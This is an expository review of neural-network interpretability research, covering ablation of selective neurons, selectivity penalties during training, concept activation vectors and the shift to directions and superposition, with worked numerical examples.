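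Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern in fully connected networks, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by a selectivity measure based on how unusual a neuron's responses to one class are. They then removed neurons cumulatively from either end of the ranking. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged over 35 to 50 networks for each setting.

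When researchers ranked all the neurons in a network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. Most of these low-information neurons were in the first layer and detected general features that later layers needed. When the researchers ranked each layer separately, neurons with high information or selectivity were usually more important than the others in their layer.

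Amjad and colleagues conclude that Simpson's paradox reconciles their results with the earlier ones, but this seems only partly right. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately, and in the CIFAR-10 network they still found a negative relationship in early layers, though none in later ones. The two teams also used different networks. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak correlation when they trained with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. The relationship probably depends on how a network was built and trained, so neither result should be treated as a general rule.

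### Removing a selective unit can help

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, analysed each layer separately, which avoided the problem of pooling units across layers. They removed units one at a time from two late layers, each with 4,096 units, in both AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper image network.

In the first of the two layers, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. In the second, the correlations were close to −0.1. Removing some selective units improved performance slightly. In one example, removing a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.05%, while removing a less selective one raised it by 0.29%. These changes are tiny, and the researchers measured them on the five images per class that the networks classified best, so the results may not apply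 to harder images.

Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet that were more selective than average and whose removal reduced the overall loss. Removing such a unit typically increased the loss for its preferred class and reduced it for the other classes, probably because raising one class's score lowers the probability the network assigns to the others. For example, a unit that responds mostly to lorries may also respond slightly to a picture of a bus, which raises the score for "lorry". Removing that unit makes the network more confident that the picture shows a bus.

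*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a network that classifies sounds. When the researchers removed 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz, the network became better at recognising country and pop.

When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once and varied the mix that remained, networks with both selective and less selective units did best, so we should not conclude that a network is better off without its selective units. Many of the "less selective" units still had strong preferences, because the researchers divided the units at the median, which was about 0.9 on an index from 0 to 1.

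### Units that carry the same information

Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units each have an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The next layer adds their activities and outputs "cat" if the total exceeds 0.5. If we remove either unit, the total for a cat falls from 2 to 1 and the output is still correct. If we remove both, the network no longer recognises cats. Testing the units one at a time would give each an importance of zero, although the network needs at least one of them.

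Now suppose the threshold is 1.5. Removing either unit makes the network miss every cat, although the other unit still carries all the information. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would repair the network. Whether an ablation causes damage therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the information and whether we let the network adjust afterwards.

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because of this problem, and found a lot of redundancy in one of their CIFAR-10 networks. They had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer, starting with the most informative, before the layer stopped supporting classification at all. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, classification depended on about 70 neurons, and the other 180 or so could be removed with almost no loss.

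An unselective neuron can also be important. Two neurons can determine the class together even though neither carries any information about it alone, and no score based on one neuron at a time can detect this. For example, if the class is "cat" exactly when one neuron is active and the other is not, both can score zero for selectivity and mutual information, but removing either would severely damage the network's ability to recognize cats.

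### Neurons in language networks

Two studies of language networks seem to disagree about whether individual neurons matter. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) found that a translation network depended heavily on a small number of neurons. They trained several networks for the same task on different data and ranked each neuron in one network by how closely its activity matched that of any neuron in another. They expected neurons with close matches in several networks to be important.

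Setting the top 50 neurons to zero, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches a human one. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 0.5 points. Many of the top neurons tracked general properties, such as punctuation or a word's position in the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how useful they were for identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Removing the top neurons in that ranking harmed the translations less. In image networks too, the units with the largest overall effect tend to be those that matter for many inputs.

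The sentiment neuron seems to show the opposite. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed this neuron and fitted a new classifier to the remaining 4,095. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on two collections of film reviews.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 92.3% |
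| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 91.5% |

They also fitted classifiers to 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons. On the short reviews, most of these classifiers did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. Comparing 100 neurons with one is hardly fair, but the result does show that information about sentiment is widespread in the network.

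Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from a translation network and left the rest unchanged, so they measured how much the network relied on those neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest instead trained a new classifier without the sentiment neuron, which tested whether the same information was available elsewhere in the network. They did not test whether the original network would write worse reviews without the neuron.

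Dalvi and colleagues show how much this difference matters. They trained a classifier to identify parts of speech from the translation network's neurons, then kept only some of the neurons and either set the rest to zero or trained a new classifier on those that remained.

| Neurons kept | Accuracy with the original classifier | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| The most useful 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
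| The least useful 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The least useful neurons seem almost worthless with the original classifier, but a classifier retrained on them reaches 80.6% accuracy. Although the task is fairly easy, since giving each word its most common part of speech is 91.6% accurate, the neurons must at least carry a lot of information about which word is present.

In recent experiments on larger language models, removing selective neurons usually hurt performance on the task they were selective for more than removing other neurons did. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units that responded most strongly to a given grammatical pattern. Removing them lowered accuracy on that pattern by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) removed 28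 neurons, about 0.006% of a model. Performance fell by 17.8% when the researchers removed neurons that had a much larger effect on examples of the task than on random text. It hardly changed when they removed neurons with a large average effect or randomly chosen neurons.

How strongly a neuron fires is an unreliable guide to how much it matters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models, and ranked them by an estimate of how much changing each one would affect the model's loss. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. Ranking neurons by activity gives a different list, because a neuron can be very active for a language without affecting what the model does with that language.

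Neurons that appear in several models also seem to be important, as Dalvi and colleagues found. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched the neurons of two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2. Removing the 2,672 Pythia neurons that had a counterpart in GPT-2, about 7% of those examined, harmed Pythia's predictions much more than removing equal numbers of other neurons from the same layers.

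### The choice of replacement value

Most of these experiments set the removed unit to zero, which affects selective and unselective units differently. The unit in the earlier example has an activity of 9 for cats and 0 for nine other classes. Setting it to zero changes its activity only for pictures of cats. Setting it to its mean of 0.9 changes its activity for every picture, removing most of the signal for cats and adding a weak "cat" signal for everything else. The choice of replacement value could therefore change which units seem most important, as well as how much damage each removal causes.

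The evidence is mixed on whether replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean does less harm. Unlike Morcos and colleagues, Amjad and colleagues found the mean slightly less damaging in a few of their networks. It would be safer to try both before concluding that one kind of unit matters more than another.

In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched language models for language-selective units, using a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), they found a small set of units whose removal greatly impaired the models on language tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the method may simply have picked out neurons with extreme values. Some neurons in language models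 typically have values far from zero, so setting them to zero is a drastic change that could disrupt a model's activity in general, whether or not those neurons have anything special to do with language.

### What removing a part cannot show

Even a perfectly clean removal may tell us little about what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by simulating the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) still started.

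Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with these results might report having found "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails if it relies on a circuit that no longer works. With a different set of games, other transistors would have looked specialised.

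Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as a visual neuron's might. None of the five they present was directly involved in setting that brightness.

A chip is a harsh comparison for a neural network, because disabling a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas removing one unit hardly affects most image networks. The evidence for Zhou and colleagues' bed unit is also better than the evidence for a Donkey Kong transistor, because the unit responds to beds and removing it most impairs the recognition of places with beds. But the researchers tested it only on naming scenes. Like the Monarch unit, it might respond to features that also occur elsewhere, and removing it would then affect tasks unrelated to bedrooms.

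Jonas and Kording suggest testing a system on tasks that isolate one function. If the chip had only repeated one arithmetic operation, disabling its transistors could have shown which ones that operation needs. They point out that isolating a function is very hard in a brain, because even a simple behaviour uses many functions at once.

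## Does selectivity help or harm learning?

Ablation removes a unit after the network has learned its task, so it can't show whether the network would have learned just as well if its units had never become selective. To find out, researchers have varied how selective units become during training.

### Training for or against selectivity

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, so researchers can discourage a property by adding it to the loss. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos did this with selectivity:

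loss = classification loss − *α* × mean selectivity

They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer, because its units have to be selective for classes. When *α* is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive *α* has the opposite effect.

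For example, with *α* = −1 and a mean selectivity of 0.35, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 lowers the total loss as long as the classification loss rises by less than 0.13, which is about how much it rises when the correct class's probability falls from 50% to 44%.

Unlike ablation, the method can show whether a network needs to learn selective units at all and whether it would do better with more selectivity. Redundancy is also less of a problem, because the penalty applies to every copy of a selective unit.

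Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained the 20-layer ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity without a penalty | Mean selectivity with a penalty | Change in accuracy on test images |
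|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward tested, *α* = 0.1, and dropped to about 25% at *α* = 5. The decline was even steeper in ResNet20.

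Many of the rewarded units in ResNet20 had "died", meaning they output zero for every image. This alone could lower accuracy by leaving the network with fewer working units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore replaced the ReLU with a version that lets through a fraction of each negative value. No units died in the new networks, but large rewards still caused accuracy to collapse.

The effects also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers still improved ResNet18. Penalising it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful in layers close to the output, though rewarding it there also lowered accuracy.

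### Had the selectivity moved elsewhere?

A network could lower its selectivity score without losing any selectivity that matters, for example by spreading that selectivity over several units. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another has 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. Both have a selectivity of 1. If training mixes them, so that the first has an activity of 1 for cats and 0.5 for dogs and the second has 0.5 for cats and 1 for dogs, each neuron's selectivity falls to 0.33. But the direction with weights (1, −0.5) has a value of 0.75 for cats and 0 for dogs, so its selectivity is 1.

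Another way to lower a unit's selectivity score is to raise its activity for every image. A unit with an activity of 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. Adding 40 to both gives 49 and 41, which lowers the score to 0.09. The unit still separates cats from other things just as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 40.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for such changes in two ways, first with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the directions in each whose activities match best. The result stays the same if the units are reversibly mixed or a constant is added. If the penalty had caused only such changes, penalised networks would resemble ordinary networks as closely as they resemble one another. Instead, they resembled ordinary networks less closely than one another, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18, and the difference grew with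 stronger penalties. The penalty therefore changed the representation itself, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the change was a loss of selectivity.

The other check measured selectivity along new directions. For each layer, the researchers searched for a set of perpendicular directions, as many as the layer had units, with the highest mean selectivity. They chose the directions on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. The stronger the penalty, the less selective these directions were, so the penalty reduced selectivity more generally, not just in individual units.

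However, the penalty did not remove class selectivity everywhere. The best directions were always more selective than the units. In the last two convolutional layers, just before the output, these directions were about as selective as those in ordinary networks, whatever the penalty. This fits the view that directions are the right unit of explanation, and it weakens the claim that these networks work without class selectivity.

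The search could also miss selective directions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a perpendicular set can't include them all. The index is also sensitive to unusual images. It works only with activities of zero or more, so Leavitt and Morcos shifted each direction's values to make the lowest one zero. If the mean along a direction is 5 for cats and 1 for everything else, and the lowest value is 0, the direction's selectivity is 0.67. A single image with a value of −10 would shift the means to 15 and 11 and lower the selectivity to 0.15, although the direction would still separate cats from other things almost as well.

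### Blurred images and deliberate attacks

A network that does well on clean photographs may fail on blurred ones. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether selectivity makes such failures more or less likely. It used versions of the test images with 15 kinds of distortion, including blur and noise.

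Without a penalty, ResNet18's average accuracy on the distorted images was 13.5%. With *α* = −2, it rose to 17%, and the penalty helped with all 15 kinds of distortion. The results were similar after accounting for some penalised networks also being better on clean images. In a 50-layer network, the penalty helped with 14 of the 15 kinds.

The effect was the opposite for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a particular network. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, then makes small changes that raise it. Less selective networks lost more accuracy under these attacks. Small pixel changes affected their output more, and their units were more uniformly sensitive from one image to the next. The researchers think this gives an attacker more units to exploit.

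How a network is trained also affects its selectivity. Training with AugMix, a method that mixes distorted versions of each training image, lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial images raised it.

Selectivity had no clear effect on a third kind of test, which used unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. Whether selectivity makes a network more robust therefore depends on the kind of test.

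### Selectivity at the start of training

If networks can do without selective units, why do they learn them? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, also used the penalty to test whether these units matter mainly early in training. The researchers penalised selectivity in the first three of the four main groups of layers in a 50-layer ImageNet network, with *α* = −20.

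When the penalty applied from the start of training, the network learned much less well and had not caught up after 60 passes through the training data. When the penalty began after the first pass or later, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. A 34-layer network and ResNet18 also did worse with the penalty from the start than with a penalty that began after five passes.

This suggests that class selectivity is useful very early in training and mostly dispensable afterwards. Early and late layers represent images in similar ways at first, and the network has connections that skip over layers. The researchers therefore speculate that selectivity lets the late layers use crude information about classes from the early layers before the network has learned anything better.

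But the early period may be less critical than it seems. When they lifted the penalty after four passes, the network recovered by about the twentieth. With *α* = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. The stronger penalty is nearly as large as an untrained network's classification loss. If the network divides its guesses evenly among 1,000 classes, that loss is about 6.9, and a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds another 6. Training can then lower the total loss almost as much by making units respond equally to every class as by learning to classify. Some of the harm may come from this competition between the two goals rather than from the lack of selective units.

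The ablation results also give only partial support. In the first three groups of layers, removing random units did more harm than removing the most selective ones, even early in training, when the selective units mattered most. Removing selective units did more harm than random removal only in the last group, where it did so throughout training.

Rewarding selectivity during the first passes lowered accuracy too. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by themselves.

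### Does selectivity harm generalisation?

Morcos and colleagues had suggested that class selectivity might be bad for a network, partly because networks trained with batch normalization had less of it. The penalty experiments allow a stronger argument:

1. Networks can classify images just as well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn.
2. With less selectivity, they classify new images better.
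3. The improvement comes from the loss of selectivity itself.
4. The same is true of other networks and other kinds of selectivity.

If all this is right, selectivity harms generalisation, and selective neurons seem a poor place to look for how networks work.

There is good evidence, from several architectures and three image datasets, that networks can work with much less class selectivity. However, a strong penalty on selectivity can be applied only once training is under way.

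There is less evidence that networks do better with less selectivity. In the original study, reducing selectivity improved accuracy on only one of the two main image datasets, Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference to ResNet20's accuracy at best, and it slightly lowered VGG16's. On the full ImageNet, Ranadive and colleagues reported no gain, though networks penalised for selectivity did almost as well as ordinary ones.

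Even on Tiny ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy peaked at a selectivity of 0.22 and was back to its starting level at 0.12. If all selectivity were harmful, accuracy should have kept rising as selectivity fell, so the gain shows at most that ResNet18 had learned too much selectivity.

We also can't be sure that losing selectivity caused the gain. Any penalty restricts what a network can learn, and many restrictions improve results on new images by making it harder to memorise the training images. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so memorising is probably a bigger problem there. To show that selectivity itself matters, we would need to compare this penalty with others that restrict the network equally but leave selectivity unchanged.

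Another weakness of the argument is that it infers how networks normally work from what they can do. In an article about the research, Meta AI (2020) compares studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust to find out what makes it move. It argues that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats just as well, we should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. But a petrol car still needs its engine to move, even though electric cars run without one. Similarly, an ordinary network may depend on its selective units, as the AlexNet trained on scenes depended on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. The experiments show that training can also find solutions that depend much less on such units, and a method that looks only for selective units would explain those networks badly.

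### Class selectivity and feature selectivity

The penalty applies only to class selectivity, so it would not affect a unit for a feature that is equally common in every class, such as vertical edges. It would penalize a unit for fur, because only four of CIFAR-10's ten classes are furry animals (cats, deer, dogs and horses). If the unit's activity were 1 for fur and 0 for everything else, its highest class mean would be 1 and the other nine classes would average 1/3, so its selectivity would be 0.5.

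This selectivity is well above ResNet20's usual mean of 0.22, and a network with a mean of about 0.01 can have very few units this selective. The strongest penalties therefore also test whether a network needs units for features that are common in some classes and rare in others, but not whether it needs units for features that all classes share.

Jumpei Ukita studied one such feature, the orientation of lines, in 2018. Ukita found that removing orientation-selective units did more damage, and that networks with more orientation selectivity generalised better. Leavitt and Morcos accept that this shows some types of selectivity are important, but point out that orientation is a simple property of an image, far less abstract than a class such as "cat".

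Selectivity for whole categories might also help a network recognise objects from new angles. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Ford Thunderbird whatever the viewpoint. Such a neuron would respond similarly to views of the car missing from the training images, so the network could still recognise it. In the study's experiments, networks whose neurons specialised more in either category or viewpoint tended to generalise better to new combinations of the two. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than a penalty experiment would give. But it concerns a harder kind of generalisation than Leavitt and Morcos's main test, which used new images of the same kind as the training images.

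Cooper et al. propose a related explanation in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They suggest that networks recognise objects in new orientations through neurons tuned to features that familiar and unfamiliar objects share. Such neurons could be highly selective for a feature but have little preference for any one object.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment to compare single neurons with distributed representations. Researchers would remove the neurons selective for curves and measure how much worse the network becomes at recognising round objects. They would then remove a direction that represents curves across many neurons. If this did more damage, it would suggest that the network relies more on the distributed representation.

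### Language models

Leavitt and Morcos warn that their results might not extend beyond image classifiers. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but some researchers have tried something similar.

In *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), Wang, Di and colleagues trained language models of three sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and penalised monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one thing. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) had proposed a way to inhibit such neurons in smaller networks.

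A language model has no fixed list of classes, so Wang and colleagues needed another measure. For each input, they squared the difference between a neuron's activity and its mean activity, then divided by the variance. A neuron with an activity of 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest scores 99 when it is active. If it is active for half the inputs, it scores 1. The score measures how unusual the activity is, so a neuron that fires for a few rare and unrelated things scores as highly as one that fires for a single rare thing. But Wang and colleagues found that known monosemantic neurons scored higher on the inputs they respond to than on other inputs.

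They penalised the top 2% of scores in two middle layers. The penalised models beat the ordinary ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered three model sizes and three question sets, with and without worked examples. The gains were small, typically about one percentage point. On one question set, where most questions have four possible answers, every model scored below 25%, no better than guessing, so small differences there mean little.

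Wang and colleagues also trained models with dropout, which is another restriction on learning. The penalty did better than dropout in 14 of the 18 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. This is some evidence that the penalty does more than restrict the model. But the researchers stopped training after a tenth of the usual number of steps, and an early advantage may not last.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, instead recommend encouraging monosemanticity. The case for inhibiting it rests partly on the idea that larger and better models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues found no such pattern among versions of GPT-2, where the two largest scored higher on their measure than a smaller one.

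They also studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. This training made the model's activity for different texts less alike, which they treat as a sign of monosemanticity. Adding a loss term that pushed the activities further apart improved the results. But this measure depends on the angles between points in activation space, which stay the same when the axes are rotated. It would give the same result whether the information was in single neurons or spread over many, so the improvement is weak evidence that selective neurons help.

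*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* may explain why researchers disagree about larger models. It examined language models with up to 30 billion parameters for neurons that recur in separately trained models. Models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many of these shared neurons.

The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective. This is judging selectivity by how strongly each neuron's outgoing weights favoured a small set of words. The average neuron can therefore become less selective as models grow, even while a shrinking share of neurons becomes more selective.

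Some of the shared neurons were extremely selective. One neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model identified almost all the JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages, with very few mistakes. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the code this neuron selected, GPT-2 learned to predict JavaScript almost as well as when they selected the code using the correct labels.

To explain the pattern, the study proposes a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Representing a feature more cleanly lowers the loss, but with diminishing returns. The best solution gives the most important features their own neurons, while the others share. In this model, the right amount of selectivity differs from feature to feature, so pushing every unit toward more or less selectivity should eventually hurt performance. ResNet18 performed worse under both large rewards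 and large penalties for selectivity, although the mathematical model was not designed to explain image classifiers trained in this way.

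## From neurons to directions: how the unit of explanation changed

Penalising selectivity made the units of ResNet18 much less selective, but some directions in its last convolutional layers stayed as selective as before. By then, many researchers had already begun to study directions rather than neurons. The papers behind this change usually argue that a network has too few neurons for all the concepts, or that many neurons are hard to interpret. Most do not base the change on the experiments in which removing selective neurons did little damage.

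### Concept vectors

The idea of meaningful directions is older than those experiments. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, in which a network represents each word as a list of numbers. They found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave numbers close to those for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" therefore works as a direction for gender, and researchers can use it without finding a neuron for gender.

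Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used directions to test whether a concept affects a network's decisions. For example, to test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (30 pictures can be enough) and a set of random pictures.
2. Record a layer's activity for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
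3. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. This is the concept activation vector.
4. Calculate, for each picture of a zebra, whether a tiny step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). For one picture, a small increase in the first neuron's activity raises the zebra score by twice the increase, and a small increase in the second neuron's activity lowers the score by the same amount as the increase. A step of 0.01 towards stripes then changes the score by 0.01 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1) = 0.004. The change is positive, so this picture counts towards the share.

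Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if the share of a class's images whose class score rose along the concept's direction differed reliably from one half. In two widely used image networks, stripes mattered for classifying zebras and the colour red for classifying fire engines.

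Kim and colleagues turned to directions because a network's pixels and activations need not match the concepts people use. They wanted people to be able to test any concept, including ones that were not among the network's labels. This motivation does not depend on whether selective neurons are important. It also means that we can learn only a limited amount about the network's own units from a concept vector, because the concept comes from whoever chose the pictures. When the researchers made a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the classifier had found a direction for suits and ties rather than for CEOs.

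### Too few neurons for the concepts

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with combinations of units, using the labelled images from Network Dissection, which cover 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they found the best single unit in a layer of AlexNet and trained a weighted combination of all the layer's units, then tested both on new images. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit.

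| Layer of AlexNet | Marking where the concept is | Telling whether the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Many of the exceptions had too few examples. A combination has more weights to learn than a single unit, so it needs more data. In the fifth layer, combinations were worse than single units at detecting 133 concepts, and 103 of these concepts had at most 20 training pictures.

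The combinations did not need to be large. For locating a concept, performance peaked at eight units for materials and parts of objects and at 16 for whole objects, though colours needed 128. Units that matched a concept well by themselves tended to get larger weights in the combination. From the third layer on, this correlation was statistically significant for about 80% of the concepts. Many of these directions therefore consist largely of a few partly selective units, so the single-neuron and distributed views overlap more than their names suggest.

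Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share units. About 15% of first-layer units were each the best single unit for at least 20 concepts. This is less striking given that they matched 682 concepts to only 64 units, an average of more than ten concepts per unit.

Fong and Vedaldi expected combinations because of a similar counting argument. A network that interprets complex scenes may need far more concepts than a layer has units, in which case some concepts must share units. They do not cite the ablation experiments. The counting argument is good for concepts that the network represents. But people chose these 1,197 concepts, and a weighted combination can detect a concept that the network never uses.

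### What the selectivity experiments imply about directions

Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks which generalise well rely less on single directions, a term they used for any weighted combination of neurons. Taken literally, this counts against directions as much as against neurons. It therefore leaves a gap in the usual account, which says that researchers moved on to directions because selective neurons turned out not to matter.

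However, their evidence about directions other than neurons is fairly thin. When they compared 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, they removed only whole units. Their test with random noise also reached other directions, but they used it only to compare networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. It does not show whether the better of two networks trained on correct labels relies less on such directions.

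A random direction is also very unlikely to represent a concept. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a direction for stripes is typically about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Researchers therefore cannot use noise in random directions to find the ones that represent concepts.

So the experiments weaken the case for neurons but don't establish one for directions. To establish one, researchers would need a test like the curve test Leavitt and Morcos proposed, which compares removing selective neurons with removing a direction.

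*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* comes closest to the usual account of the shift from neurons to directions. After reviewing the selectivity experiments, it suggests that researchers should focus on distributed representations, and it cites Net2Vec as an example. But it mainly criticizes the field's methods, arguing that researchers rely too much on intuition, which can fail badly in spaces with many dimensions. For example, most values from a one-dimensional normal distribution lie near the middle, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell far from it.

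Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many methods still produced almost the same maps. These maps look convincing because they tend to highlight edges, which people notice anyway.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim about neurons useful. The claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that the network depends on them. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower accuracy, and an even better one predicts which images will be affected and by how much. Claims about directions should meet the same standard.

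### Polysemantic neurons

The researchers who did most to popularise directions in language models came to them by studying neurons. Chris Olah and colleagues had been describing individual neurons in image networks, and by 2017 they had found some that responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

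This is a different problem from the one in the ablation experiments. A polysemantic neuron may be important to a network, but we can't tell from its activity whether the input shows a cat or a car.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started from this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They cite Morcos and colleagues as an example of scepticism about interpretable neurons, and note that other researchers had responded with very detailed studies of a few neurons. But it was polysemantic neurons that led to the superposition hypothesis, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The selectivity experiments seem to have had little influence on this part of the shift.

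### Five features in two neurons

A layer of two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. We can fit in five features by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. When a feature is active, it adds 1 to the layer's activity along its own direction.

To read a feature, we project the activity onto the feature's direction, subtract 0.309 and set negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, the projection onto its own direction is 1, so its readout is 0.69. Its two neighbours, 72° away, have projections of cos 72° = 0.309, and the other two, 144° away, have projections of −0.81, so all four readouts are 0. Although the five directions overlap, the readout identifies the active feature.

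Two active features can cause trouble:

| Active features | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features can be active together without confusion. But if the first and third are both active, they mostly cancel out, and we read only the second, which isn't active. This is the same kind of error as Földiák's "ghost" items. This error affects five of the ten possible pairs.

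The scheme therefore needs features that are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then exactly one is active in 90% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, this falls to 16%.

The neurons themselves look polysemantic. If the first feature lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activity is 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for the second and fifth, and −0.81 for the third and fourth. (These neurons have no ReLU, so their activity can be negative.)

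Elhage and colleagues did not build in this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a list of features, *x*, into fewer neurons, *h*, and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a set of learned constants, like the −0.309 in our example. Training reduced the squared differences between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance.

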